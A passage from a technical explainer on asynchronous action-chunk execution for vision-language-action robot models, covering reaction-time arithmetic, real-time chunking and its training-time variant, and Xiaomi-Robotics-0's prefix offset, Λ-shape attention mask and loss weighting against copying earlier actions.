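A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly, because smoothness depends on how well successive actions fit together, not on how soon they reflect a change in the scene.

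Lu and colleagues calculated reaction times for both modes. In the best case, the event happens just before an inference starts, and the robot responds as soon as that inference ends. In the worst case, it happens just after the inference has started, so only the following inference can take it into account. A synchronous robot then has to finish the current inference, carry out the resulting actions and compute again:

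worst case, synchronous = 2 × latency + execution time

An asynchronous robot is already moving during the current inference, which removes one latency from the total:

worst case, asynchronous = latency + execution time

Events can happen at any moment in the cycle, so the average lies halfway between the best and the worst case. With a latency of 80 milliseconds and 30 actions a second, the formulas give these reaction times:

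| Actions between inferences (T_e) | Synchronous: average | Synchronous: worst | Asynchronous: average | Asynchronous: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 170 ms | 260 ms | 130 ms | 180 ms |
| 10 | 287 ms | 493 ms | 247 ms | 413 ms |
| 15 | 370 ms | 660 ms | 330 ms | 580 ms |
| 27 | 570 ms | 1,060 ms | 530 ms | 980 ms |

Waiting for the next tick adds 20 milliseconds to the asynchronous figures.

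The overlap alone shortens the reaction time by only half the latency on average, or 40 milliseconds, which is small compared with the effect of chance. For π0.5, which also took 80 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, Lu and colleagues calculated that the asynchronous robot would react sooner than the synchronous one in 72% of cases when both planned as often as possible. For T_e = 15, the same calculation gives only 57%.

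Planning more often has a much larger effect. Reducing T_e from 15 to 3 cuts the asynchronous robot's average reaction time from 330 to 130 milliseconds. A synchronous robot could also plan after every three actions, but it would then stand still for 80 of every 180 milliseconds. So the overlap improves reaction time mainly by letting the robot plan often without stopping.

Frequent planning keeps the graphics card busy for 80 of every 100 milliseconds, and the arm switches chunks ten times a second. This works well only if consecutive chunks fit together. In Black and colleagues' simulations with a one-step delay, real-time chunking succeeded more often as the robot carried out fewer actions per chunk, while naive switching improved less consistently.

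A long prefix slows reactions. If the software always uses a prefix of 6 to protect against late chunks, and inference takes its usual 80 milliseconds, the arm enters the new chunk at step 3, but steps 3 to 5 only repeat old actions. The first action that reflects the new images comes at step 6, after 200 milliseconds. With T_e = 15, the average reaction time rises to 450 milliseconds, compared with 370 for the synchronous robot. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* specifies only that the prefix was at least as long as the inference, so the robot in the tests may or may not have had this extra delay.

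A table-tennis experiment by Lu and colleagues separates reaction speed from smoothness. They trained π0.5 on about 14 minutes of demonstrations to return balls with a racket mounted on a robot arm. The synchronous robot was too slow to respond to the incoming balls. Naive switching and training-time real-time chunking, the method Xiaomi builds on, follow the same schedule and so react about equally fast. Training-time real-time chunking scored moderately higher, which Lu and colleagues attribute to its smoother swing.

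### Acting on old images

By the time an asynchronous robot switches to a new chunk, its arm has moved from the position shown in the images. At 30 centimetres a second, it travels 3 centimetres in the 100 milliseconds before the switch. *VLASH* describes this as a misalignment between the interval for which the model plans actions and the later interval when the robot carries them out.

The prefix deals with part of this problem. It contains the commands the arm will follow during inference, so the model can plan from where they will leave the arm. But it contains no information about changes in the scene. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that the surroundings also change during inference, so the planned actions may no longer be the best ones. If a brick slips during inference, the new chunk still sends the hand to the brick's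 old position.

However, the images are only slightly older than in synchronous execution. The asynchronous robot starts the actions it uses from each chunk 100 to 567 milliseconds after the images are taken, compared with 80 to 547 milliseconds for a synchronous robot that carries out 15 actions per chunk. The model does have to predict the arm's movement further ahead, because the asynchronous robot uses steps 3 to 17 of each chunk instead of steps 0 to 14.

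Later actions in a chunk are harder to predict because the current image gives less information about them. In tests with π0.5, Lu and colleagues found that roughly the first ten actions of a chunk came close to their final values after a few flow-matching steps, while later actions took longer to settle. An asynchronous robot therefore skips three of the easiest predictions in each chunk and uses three harder ones instead.

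Wang and colleagues point out that the actions in the prefix are even older. In the example, the model planned old steps 15 to 17 from images taken half a second before the new ones. If the scene has changed since then, these actions may be wrong, but the new plan still has to continue from them. With T_e = 15, this affects 3 of every 15 actions. With T_e = 3, it affects all of them, although the model plans them from much more recent images.

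*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* describes the asynchronous versions as less reactive than the synchronous ones in the Lego test and attributes their less precise grasps to this. Based on the reaction-time formulas alone, the asynchronous versions should be more reactive. The difference could come from a prefix that lasts longer than the inference, from the arm's movement since the last image, or from the model learning to copy the prefix and relying too little on the images.

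## Making each new chunk continue from actions already committed

An ordinary VLA generates every action in a chunk from noise and has no input for the prefix, the actions that the robot has already committed to, so a new chunk won't necessarily continue from them. Physical Intelligence published two solutions in 2025. Real-time chunking (RTC), from June, steers an ordinary model while it generates the chunk. Training-time RTC, from December, trains the network to take the prefix as an input. Xiaomi's method builds on training-time RTC.

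### Filling in a chunk like a gap in a picture

Before RTC, Physical Intelligence mostly avoided this problem by using synchronous execution, so each chunk started from rest. According to its paper *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), all the measured results for π0 and π0.5 came from robots run this way.

RTC borrows inpainting from image editing. Image generators that use diffusion or flow matching can fill in a missing part of a photograph to fit its surroundings, even without being trained to do so. RTC applies the same method to a chunk of actions. If inference takes three control steps, the software freezes the first three actions of the new chunk at the old chunk's values, and the model fills in the rest.

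The frozen actions influence the others because the network processes the whole chunk at once. If the first three actions are frozen and lift the arm towards a route over an obstacle, the network tends to complete that route, because switching to a route below the obstacle would produce a chunk unlike any of the demonstrations.

### The correction at each flow step

A flow-matching model can't simply hold some of its outputs fixed. RTC instead adds a correction to the velocity at every step, which Black and colleagues adapted from earlier work on image inpainting. The program first works out where the half-finished chunk, ã^τ, would end up if the current velocity stayed the same:

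â = ã^τ + (1 − τ) · v_θ

It then compares this forecast with the old chunk's actions, Y, and changes the velocity to reduce the difference:

v_guided = v_θ + g(τ) · (Y − â)ᵀ diag(W) · ∂â/∂ã^τ

W contains a weight for each action, which is 1 if the action is frozen and 0 if the model may choose it freely. The derivative ∂â/∂ã^τ measures how much the forecast would change if the numbers in the half-finished chunk changed slightly. The program needs it because it can adjust only those numbers, not the forecast itself. To calculate the correction, it uses backpropagation, the procedure that engineers otherwise use to train a network. The factor g(τ) sets the strength of the correction:

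g(τ) = min(β, (τ² + (1 − τ)²) / (τ(1 − τ)))

Suppose a chunk consists of a single number, and the plausible values for this action form a bell curve with a variance of one. At τ = 0.6, the half-finished value is 0.2 and the network's velocity is 0.75, so the forecast is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.5. The old chunk has 0.8 for the same action, a difference of 0.3. For this bell curve, the derivative is 1.15 and g is 2.17, so the correction is 1.15 × 2.17 × 0.3 ≈ 0.75. Adding it doubles the velocity to 1.5. At that velocity, the value rises by 0.6 over the remaining 0.4 and reaches 0.8, the old chunk's value.

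A real network's forecast is a nonlinear function of its input, so the derivative only approximates how the forecast changes. The frozen actions are therefore close to the old ones but not identical. When the images leave only one plausible action, the forecast hardly depends on the noise. The derivative is then close to zero, and the correction can do little to match the new chunk to the old one.

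The cap β prevents the correction from becoming too strong. Image inpainting often uses around 100 small steps, but a robot's model takes a few large ones, and a strong correction over a large step can make the chunk diverge. With five flow steps, g would be infinite at the first, where τ = 0, and 4.25, 2.17, 2.17 and 4.25 at the other four. Black and colleagues set β to 5, so the cap affects only the first step. Raising β above 5 brought no further benefit in simulation and produced jerkier movements in chunks for the real robot.

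### Weaker guidance for later actions

Freezing only the actions the robot is certain to carry out often isn't enough. When the delay is short, the program compares only two or three actions, so the new chunk may still switch to another route soon after them. RTC therefore also uses the remaining actions in the old chunk that overlap with the new one. Their weights fall from nearly 1 to 0, because plans further ahead are less certain and the model should be free to revise them.

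For an overlapping action i beyond the frozen ones, the weight is

W_i = c_i · (e^(c_i) − 1) / (e − 1), with c_i = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1)

H is the length of the chunk, s the number of actions that the robot carries out from each chunk, and d the delay in steps. With the numbers from the previous section's example (H = 30, s = 15 and d = 3), the weights would be as follows:

| Step of the new chunk | Weight | Effect |
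|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | Frozen at the old actions |
| 3 | 0.81 | Strong pull towards the old action |
| 6 | 0.40 | Moderate pull |
| 9 | 0.16 | Weak pull |
| 12 | 0.03 | Almost free |
| 15 to 29 | 0 | Free, because the old chunk has ended |

In Black and colleagues' simulated benchmark, freezing alone did somewhat worse than the falling weights, mainly when the delay was short. This supports using falling weights but isn't evidence for this particular curve. *DiscreteRTC* (2026), which proposes a different kind of model for asynchronous execution, objects that the curve is hand-crafted and the same in every situation. If a brick has just slipped, the old plan deserves less weight than before, but the formula depends only on the step numbers.

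### Tests on real robots

Black and colleagues tested RTC on two-armed robots controlled by π0.5. Besides the candle and network cable tasks, the robots had to make a bed, fold a shirt, fold clothes from a bin and put dishes in a sink. They attempted each task ten times with each combination of method and delay, for a total of 480 episodes and 28 hours of robot time. The researchers mainly compared RTC with synchronous execution, in which the robot pauses after every half-second of movement.

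On an RTX 4090, π0.5 took 76 milliseconds to generate each chunk without RTC and 97 with it. The network connection, image resizing and other work brought the total to about 109 milliseconds for a stationary robot and 139 for a mobile one. The team also added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds to imitate a larger model or a distant server. At the longest delay, RTC had to freeze about 16 of the 50 actions in each chunk.

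The main measure was throughput, the share of a task that the robot completed divided by the time it took. RTC had the highest throughput at every delay, and its throughput did not fall when 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay were added. The synchronous robot became steadily slower as the delay grew. Its pauses alone would cut throughput by about a quarter with an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, because each cycle would lengthen from about 590 to 790 milliseconds.

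RTC's lead was less certain at the ordinary latency, as Black and colleagues report statistically significant differences only for the two longer delays. Each average covers 60 episodes, ten for each of six very different tasks, so a modest advantage is hard to distinguish from chance.

RTC also improved the final score on some tasks. On most tasks, the synchronous robot eventually reached a similar score because it could retry after a mistake. But RTC scored much higher on the candle task, which allowed no second attempt. It also scored higher on making the bed, the hardest task, even though the robot could retry.

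The objects in these tasks mostly stay where they are unless the robot moves them, so an image a third of a second old still shows the scene fairly accurately, and the new chunk mainly has to fit the arm's own movement. The results are weaker evidence for tasks in which objects move on their own. The simulated benchmark includes such tasks, and RTC handled delay better than the alternatives there, but its success rate still fell as the delay grew. Black and colleagues mention walking robots as a more dynamic case that they tested only in simulation.

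### What the correction costs

RTC is meant to deal with slow inference and works on an existing flow-matching model without retraining, but it makes inference itself slower. At each flow step, the computer has to run the network forwards and then backpropagate through it. Ayoub Agouzoul estimates in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which roughly triples the arithmetic per step.

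This estimate is close to the measured delay. Waseem and Hassan report 2.3 milliseconds per flow step for π0.5, so five backward passes, each taking twice as long, would add 23 milliseconds. Black and colleagues measured an added delay of 21 milliseconds.

Xiaomi's DiT and the part of π0.5 that generates actions each have roughly 0.3 billion parameters, so RTC would probably add a similar delay to both. That would raise Xiaomi's 80 milliseconds to about 100, leaving no margin before the third tick of the robot's clock.

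RTC's correction adds proportionally less time when the vision-language part dominates the computation. Agouzoul measured SmolVLA, a small open model, on an RTX 3090. Generating a chunk took 405 milliseconds without a correction, 470 with RTC and 403 with the training-time version. The difference between 403 and 405 is within the variation of the measurement.

### Training the network to accept a prefix

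Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, removed the correction by changing the model's training. The usual training mixes every action in a recorded chunk with noise. Their version picks a random delay d for each example and leaves the first d actions clean, as if the robot had already committed to them. The model learns to produce the remaining actions from the images and this prefix. Because d varies, a single model can handle a range of delays.

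This takes three changes. The network must accept a separate value of τ for each action, so that the program can mark the prefix as finished (τ = 1) while the rest is still noisy:

τ_i = 1 for i < d, and τ_i = τ for i ≥ d

The program then mixes each action with noise according to its own τ_i, which leaves the prefix unchanged:

ã_i = τ_i a_i + (1 − τ_i) ε_i

Finally, the loss covers only the actions after the prefix:

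L(θ) = average over i ≥ d of ‖v_i − (a_i − ε_i)‖²

Suppose the program draws a delay of 4 for a chunk of 30 actions. The network receives actions 0 to 3 exactly as the demonstrator performed them, and actions 4 to 29 with noise. The training loss ignores the network's outputs for the first four actions. Training on them would serve no purpose, because the correct velocity there depends on noise that the network's input no longer contains.

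On the robot, before each flow step, the computer writes the committed actions into the first positions of the chunk, sets their τ to 1, and runs the network forwards as usual. This keeps the committed actions exact, whereas RTC only pulls the new chunk towards them. The network needs no extra parameters, because a diffusion transformer already uses τ to scale and shift the numbers inside each layer, and these adjustments can differ from one action to the next.

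In training, the prefix comes from the same demonstration as the actions that follow it, so it is always a sensible start for them. On the robot, the prefix comes from the model's own earlier plan, which may be wrong. Training therefore includes few examples of correcting a bad prefix, and the network may learn to copy the prefix, which is the problem Xiaomi's additions address.

### How the two versions compare

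In the simulated benchmark, Black and colleagues trained both versions for 32 passes through the data. RTC used a model trained in the ordinary way throughout. For the training-time version, they took the same model after 24 passes and trained it with prefixes for the last eight. They tested delays of 0 to 4 steps with chunks of eight actions and ran 2,048 trials per data point.

The training-time version solved more tasks at delays of two steps or more, and its lead widened as the delay grew. At delays of 0 and 1, it did very slightly worse. Black and colleagues suggest this is because the first actions in a chunk get less training, since they often belong to the prefix and then don't count towards the loss. They explain the advantage at longer delays by RTC's heavier reliance on a straight-line approximation when it fits a chunk to a longer prefix.

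Agouzoul independently found the same pattern, using ten of the twelve simulated tasks and longer chunks. With 16 actions per chunk, the two versions performed about equally at delays of 0 and 1, and the training-time version did better at longer delays. With 30 actions per chunk and long delays of up to 15 steps, RTC was barely better than naive switching.

Agouzoul also tested SmolVLA on a second benchmark, LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, using chunks of 50 actions. The results were less favourable. Without delay, RTC succeeded in about 75% of trials, naive switching in about 61%, and the training-time version in 57% to 60%. At a delay of 20 steps, RTC fell to about 20%, naive switching to between 10% and 12%, and the training-time version to between 25% and 33%.

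An eight-action prefix takes up half of a 16-action chunk but only 16% of a 50-action one, which contradicts Agouzoul's suggestion that long chunks make the prefix too large a share. The schedule may be a better explanation. According to the paper, the simulated robot executed all 50 actions of each chunk, and under the limits that RTC normally requires, this leaves no old actions to form a prefix. We may therefore learn little from the LIBERO figures about a robot that switches halfway through a chunk, as in the examples for Xiaomi's robot.

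Black and colleagues compared the versions on real robots using π0.6, the successor to π0.5. The tasks were building a cardboard box and making espresso, which included grinding, tamping, extracting and pouring. They adapted one copy of the model with prefixes and another without, each for 8,000 training steps with 512 examples per step. Total latency averaged 135 milliseconds for RTC and 108 for the training-time version, or about seven and five control steps at 50 Hz.

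The two versions had similar success rates and took similar amounts of time, and both were faster than synchronous execution. Saving 27 milliseconds did not make the robot noticeably faster, probably because the arm keeps moving during inference in both versions. The paper's introduction mentions improved performance over RTC on these tasks, but its results support only similar performance. The error bars for success rates show 68% intervals, so they don't rule out a modest difference in either direction.

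The test does show that a model can learn to use prefixes after its base training. The π0.6 base model was trained without them, and 8,000 steps of adaptation were enough to match RTC. Physical Intelligence also used the training-time version in its public espresso-making demonstration.

### Limits of the training-time version

Black and colleagues name two drawbacks. The network accepts only a hard prefix, so it can't give the later overlapping actions gradually decreasing weights, as RTC does. Engineers also have to choose in advance which delays to train for.

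*Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) addresses the first drawback by training with a soft prefix. Each overlapping action j gets a weight ω_j between 0 and 1, which changes its τ to ω_j + (1 − ω_j)τ. An action with a weight of 1 counts as finished, as in the hard prefix, while one with a weight of 0.5 starts at τ = 0.5, as if it were already half generated. The tests on a physical robot were preliminary, with ten trials for each of three methods on one sorting task.

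The choice of training delays may matter less than Black and colleagues feared. In Agouzoul's simulated tasks with 30-action chunks, models trained for delays of up to 4, 8 and 15 steps performed almost identically, and success declined only gradually at delays beyond the training range. However, these models have about 310,000 parameters and receive exact descriptions of the scene instead of camera images. A VLA with billions of parameters might be more sensitive to the choice of delays.

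Another objection is that retraining a large VLA is expensive and, as *DiscreteRTC* points out, can damage what the model already does well. For SmolVLA, Agouzoul calculated that a robot would have to run RTC for about 2.9 million episodes before the extra computation exceeded the computation needed for training. Engineers with a finished model and a short delay therefore have a good reason to use RTC. This reason is weaker for Xiaomi, which has to adapt its model to each robot anyway and can include the prefix in that training.

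### Xiaomi's version

Xiaomi adds the prefix only during post-training, when it adapts the general model to a particular robot using that robot's own data. The committed actions go into the DiT. For a prefix of three actions, its input is this sequence of 32 tokens:

[sink], joint state, 3 clean actions, 27 noisy actions

The prefix doesn't lengthen the sequence, so it adds almost no computing time. The vision-language part doesn't receive the prefix.

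Xiaomi and Physical Intelligence both train with prefixes of up to 200 milliseconds, which is 6 steps for Xiaomi and 10 of Physical Intelligence's shorter steps. In both cases the range starts at 0. This maximum gives Xiaomi more margin because it is 2.5 times the latency of Xiaomi's model, compared with 1.9 times the 108-millisecond latency in the π0.6 tests.

| | Training-time RTC with π0.6 | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 |
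|---|---|---|
| Actions per second | 50 | 30 |
| Prefix lengths in training | 0 to 10 steps | 0 to 6 steps |
| Longest delay covered | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Latency in use | 108 ms, including the network | 80 ms for the model |
| Mark for clean actions | separate τ for each action | shifted position numbers |

Physical Intelligence sampled every delay equally often when training for its real robots. In simulation, it sampled long delays less often because they needed less training. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* lists the seven possible prefix lengths but not their probabilities. If all were equally likely, one example in seven would have no prefix, and three in seven would have a prefix of four to six actions, longer than an 80-millisecond inference needs. These longer prefixes would prepare the model for slower inferences but leave it less practice with the usual delay.

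The two methods also differ in how the network distinguishes clean actions from noisy ones. In Physical Intelligence's version, it uses the separate τ. The description of Xiaomi's training mentions no separate values, and the method uses the tokens' position numbers instead. The DiT uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each token's query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the sequence, so the result of comparing two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Xiaomi adds 10 to the position numbers of all noisy actions, so the first noisy action appears to come 11 places after the last clean one instead of directly after it. Distances within each group stay the same.

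This gap marks where the prefix ends but doesn't stop later actions from attending to it. Under the DiT's original attention rule, every action can attend to all earlier ones, so even the last action in the chunk could copy the committed movement.

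## Keeping the model from copying its earlier actions

A prefix makes chunks join smoothly because a moving arm rarely changes direction within a tenth of a second. For the same reason, the rest of the chunk is easy to predict from the prefix. During training, a network can reach a low error by continuing the committed movement, and it may then learn too little about when the images show that a different one is needed. Cai and colleagues call this a shortcut and say it makes robots less reactive.

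### A low error without using the images

Suppose a gripper has closed on a brick and is rising by 1 centimetre per control step. The prefix contains the heights 4, 5 and 6 centimetres, and the model has to produce the next six heights. The demonstrator keeps lifting if the gripper still holds the brick, but stops and goes back down if the brick has slipped out.

| Step of the chunk | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
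|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, brick held | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Demonstration, brick missed | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Prefix extended in a straight line | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

Extending the prefix in a straight line fits the first demonstration exactly. In the second, it is wrong by 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 centimetres, a mean squared error of 27.5. If one recorded chunk in 50 contains a missed grasp, the mean squared error over all chunks is only 0.55. A network that uses the images and reacts to every miss, but places each action 0.8 centimetres off, has a mean squared error of 0.64, so it scores worse than a network that extends the prefix and never corrects a missed grasp.

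With enough examples, a large network can learn both to extend the prefix and to turn back when the gripper is empty. But extending the prefix removes most of the error early in training, and the remaining error comes from a few rare examples.

Copying can also sustain itself. In the recordings, a steadily rising prefix is some evidence that the grasp worked, because a demonstrator who sees that they missed the brick soon stops lifting. The robot planned its own prefix before the miss, so that prefix rises whether or not the brick is in the gripper. If the new chunk continues the lift, the next prefix will rise too. Cai and colleagues suspect this is why a robot kept repeating a failed towel fling.

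### Copycat policies and causal confusion

Researchers met this problem long before VLAs, in imitation learning, which trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on recordings of an expert. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists papers going back to 2006 in which policies that received past observations as well as the latest one did worse than policies that received only the latest. The policies with the history did worse because an expert's successive actions are so similar that they learned to predict each action from the ones before it.

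This fault has had several names. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) called it causal misidentification, because the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) introduced the "copycat" problem, in which a policy repeats its previous action, and demonstrated it in several environments. The name "inertia problem" comes from driving. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes how a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

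Testing a policy on recorded demonstrations doesn't reveal whether it is copying its earlier actions. According to *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), a policy that does this has low error on both its training data and recordings it has never seen, yet performs poorly when it is in control. Xiaomi's engineers would have the same difficulty, because the prefix in an unseen recording still comes from a demonstrator who was watching the scene, so the model can predict the next actions well by extending it.

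Without the prefix, Xiaomi's model has little to copy from because it receives only the current images and joint state, like the single-observation policies in the older papers. The prefix adds a short sequence of earlier actions, which brings back the old problem of the model copying them.

The early remedies had limited success. The 2019 paper tested its solution only in simplified, synthetic settings. The 2020 paper's method worked on six simulated control tasks, but its gains with camera images were not significant. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, from November 2026, still describes this class of faults as an ongoing risk. Each case has needed either its own fix or expensive help from an expert who supplies the right actions while the policy runs.

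The same paper mentions that some researchers instead attribute these failures to covariate shift, in which a policy's own small errors take it into situations the recordings barely cover, where it would do badly even if it copied nothing. To tell the two explanations apart on a robot with a prefix, researchers can keep the images the same and change only the prefix.

### The same problem on another robot

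*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison. Its models use training-time RTC with settings close to Xiaomi's: 30 actions a second, chunks of 30 actions, and prefixes of 0 to 7 actions in training. In one example, the robot misses a bottle it should throw into a bin, and the researchers generated the next chunk with and without the prefix. With the prefix, the arm carried on to the bin without the bottle, while the chunk generated without the prefix was less smooth but responded to the missed grasp. Both chunks started from the same view, so an unfamiliar scene can't explain the difference, though this is a single example.

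They also tested one trained model on folding T-shirts with different prefix lengths. With a prefix of four actions, the robot finished 5 of 10 attempts and took 309 seconds on average. With a prefix of one, it finished 8 of 10 and took 237 seconds. If prefix length made no difference, chance would produce a gap of at least three completions about a third of the time, so these results support the bottle example only weakly.

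Allshire and colleagues consider a shorter prefix the simplest remedy, though it makes motion somewhat less smooth. Xiaomi can't shorten its prefix as much as the T-shirt test allows, because its model takes 80 milliseconds per chunk and so needs a prefix of at least three actions. The model in the T-shirt test takes about 37.5 milliseconds, slightly more than one control step.

Engineers sometimes want the model to follow the prefix. When a person takes over Allshire and colleagues' robot to correct it and then hands back control, the software gives the model the person's last few actions as the prefix. This makes the handover smoother and lets the person choose which of several possible movements the robot continues with. A good remedy therefore must keep the prefix's influence on the first new actions and reduce it on the later ones.

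### An offset of 10 for the noisy actions

Xiaomi's simplest remedy is the offset of 10, which helps the network tell noisy actions from clean ones. The distinction matters because the same number means different things in the two places. A value of 0.5 in the prefix is the action itself. Among the noisy actions at τ = 0.2, a value of 0.5 is one-fifth action and four-fifths noise. If the possible actions form a bell curve around zero with a variance of one, the best guess for the action behind it is

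(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.15

If the network treated a clean action as a noisy one, it would therefore discard most of the action's information, and the new chunk might not connect with the old one.

The offset makes the prefix easier to identify, but it doesn't necessarily make it harder to copy. A network that can identify the prefix reliably might even follow it more closely. The offset could still reduce copying indirectly. In general training, the DiT learned how an action relates to the one immediately before it. With the offset, the last clean action appears 11 places before the first noisy one, so that learned relation may not carry over to the prefix. Cai and colleagues mention only the goal of making the prefix easier to identify, and they don't explain why they chose an offset of 10.

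### The Λ-shape attention mask

For asynchronous training, Xiaomi replaces the DiT's causal mask, which lets each action attend to all earlier ones, with a Λ-shape mask. A noisy action can still attend to the attention sink, the joint state and, through the cache, the images and the instruction. The only other actions it can attend to are those of the previous w steps.

The table below uses a short chunk of eight actions, a prefix of three and w = 2. These numbers are only for illustration.

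| | Cache, sink, joint state | Clean 0 | Clean 1 | Clean 2 | Noisy 3 | Noisy 4 | Noisy 5 | Noisy 6 | Noisy 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Noisy 3** | yes | – | yes | yes | itself | – | – | – | – |
| **Noisy 4** | yes | – | – | yes | yes | itself | – | – | – |
| **Noisy 5** | yes | – | – | – | yes | yes | itself | – | – |
| **Noisy 6** | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | itself | – |
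| **Noisy 7** | yes | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | itself |

Under the causal mask, every cell to the left of "itself" would be "yes". The Λ-shape mask leaves only a column on the left and a diagonal band, which together look like the two strokes of the letter Λ.

Actions 3 and 4 can attend to the prefix, so the arm continues smoothly from the old chunk. Actions from 5 onwards cannot attend to the prefix directly, but they can still attend to the images in every layer. In the brick example, the arm would begin by rising a little further, as the demonstrator's did. The view of the empty gripper would then have more influence on the rest of the chunk.

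The mask's effect depends on w, which neither the technical report nor the project page gives. Exactly w noisy actions can attend to at least part of the prefix, provided the chunk is long enough. In the earlier example, where the robot carries out steps 3 to 17 of each chunk, five of those 15 actions can attend directly to the prefix if w = 5, and all of them can if w = 15. In the second case, the mask blocks access to the prefix only for actions that the robot will discard. If w is very small, each action can attend to few neighbours, and the later part of the movement may become less coherent.

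Together, the Λ-shape mask and the offset also make it possible to identify a clean action by distance alone, as long as w is no more than 10. Under the causal mask, an apparent distance of 11 places could separate noisy action 14 from noisy action 3, or noisy action 3 from clean action 2. With the Λ-shape mask, noisy neighbours are 1 to w places away and clean ones are 11 to w + 10 places away, so the two ranges don't overlap.

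### Where the mask comes from

Xiaomi took the mask from language models. One source is *LM-Infinite* by Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), which deals with texts far longer than those a model was trained on. Its mask lets each token attend only to the first few tokens of the text and the most recent ones.

Language models still use sliding windows of this kind. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a Xiaomi language model that has one layer with access to the whole text after every five layers with a 128-token window. In a language model, the window reduces the computation needed for long texts, but it also blocks access to distant words. The DiT's sequence has only 32 tokens, so a window saves almost no computation, and Xiaomi uses it to block access to the more distant actions.

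Other robot models use stricter masks against similar shortcuts. In the successor, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, the vision-language part also learns to propose actions, because this speeds up training. The DiT performed worse when it could attend to the tokens behind those proposals. Xiaomi suspected that the DiT was copying the proposals, and hid the tokens from it completely. *VLAFlow* (2026) trains some tokens to predict how the scene will develop and hides the actions from them, so that the prediction can't be based on the recorded movement. The hidden tokens were dispensable in both cases, whereas Xiaomi-Robotics-0 needs the prefix because the new chunk has to start from it.

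### How the prefix can still reach later actions

According to the technical report, later actions can't attend to the prefix, so they have to attend to other signals, such as the images. This is true of direct attention within one layer, but the DiT has 16 layers, and its architecture suggests that information from the prefix can still reach later actions indirectly through successive layers. Xiaomi hasn't published a measurement of how much information reaches them this way.

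In the earlier table with w = 2, noisy actions 3 and 4 take in information from the prefix in the first layer. In the second layer, actions 5 and 6 attend to 3 and 4, which contain some of that information. Each further layer extends the reach by w steps, so 16 layers can carry information 16 × w steps beyond the last clean action.

| Window (w) | Reach after 1 layer | Reach after 16 layers | Last action reached in a 30-action chunk with a prefix of 3 |
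|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | 16 steps | 18 |
| 2 | 2 steps | 32 steps | 29 (the last) |
| 5 | 5 steps | 80 steps | 29 (the last) |

Even the smallest window reaches every action the robot carries out in the earlier schedule (steps 3 to 17). The network also runs five times per chunk, with the half-finished actions from one flow step used as input to the next. Those actions already reflect the prefix to some extent.

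Information from the prefix can probably reach later actions only through neighbouring actions. The sink and the joint state come earlier in the sequence than the actions, so they can't attend to the actions if the new mask keeps the causal order. The vision-language part computes the cache without the prefix. In models with a memory, the memory is another possible path. *μVLA* (2026) compares such designs and lists separately whether each one keeps action tokens out of its memory.

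The mask still makes copying harder. With w = 2, information from the prefix must pass through 14 rounds of mixing with other information and still be usable when it reaches the last action in the chunk. The images are available directly in each layer, so training is likely to strengthen the connection to them first. MiMo-V2-Flash's full-access layers also suggest that relaying is weaker than direct access, since its designers evidently did not want to rely on relaying through windows alone. Experiments would have to show how much the mask weakens the shortcut in Xiaomi's model.

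Closing the path completely would be a mistake, because action 5 has to follow on from action 4, and action 4 from the prefix. If action 5 had no information about the direction of travel, the jump that the prefix is supposed to prevent could occur two steps later.

The noisy actions also give the network a shortcut. During training they contain part of the recorded movement, and *T4CT* (2026) points out that, except at high noise, they already reveal which of several possible actions the demonstrator chose. The network can then reduce its error without using much other information. *T4CT* makes this argument about a robot's memory of earlier events, but it also applies to camera images.

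Xiaomi's mask probably helps here as well. At τ = 0.2, the noise in each value is four times as large as the action's contribution. Under the causal mask, the last action in the chunk can attend to 26 earlier noisy actions. If the recorded actions are similar, averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of about five and makes the movement recognisable. With a window of only two or three actions, most of the noise remains. Xiaomi also favours noisier mixtures in training, which has a similar effect. This matters on the robot because every chunk starts from pure noise there, so the first flow step has no recorded movement to use.

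### More weight on large errors

For training examples with a prefix, Xiaomi also gives larger errors more weight in the flow-matching loss. It uses the L1 error, which is based on the absolute differences between the actions the network currently predicts and the recorded ones.

Xiaomi doesn't publish the weighting formula in the technical report or on the project page, but a weight of 1 plus the average absolute error in centimetres shows the intended effect. In the missed-grasp example, extending the prefix in a straight line is wrong by 4.2 centimetres on average, so that chunk gets a weight of 5.2. This raises the average error over 50 chunks from 0.55 to a weighted 2.8. The network that uses the images but is always 0.8 centimetres off gets a weight of 1.8 everywhere, which raises its error from 0.64 to only 1.2, so training now favours the network that corrects missed grasps.

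The two descriptions don't make clear whether the weight applies to a whole chunk or to each action. The technical report describes prioritising samples with larger deviations, which suggests one weight per chunk, but the project page describes higher weights for actions with larger deviations. If each action has its own weight, the last steps of the missed grasp would count most, because the straight line and the demonstration are furthest apart there.

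Large errors can have causes other than copying the prefix. A demonstrator may have made a clumsy movement, and the weighting then trains the network more strongly to reproduce it. The error can also be large when two routes are equally good and the network predicts one while the demonstrator took the other.

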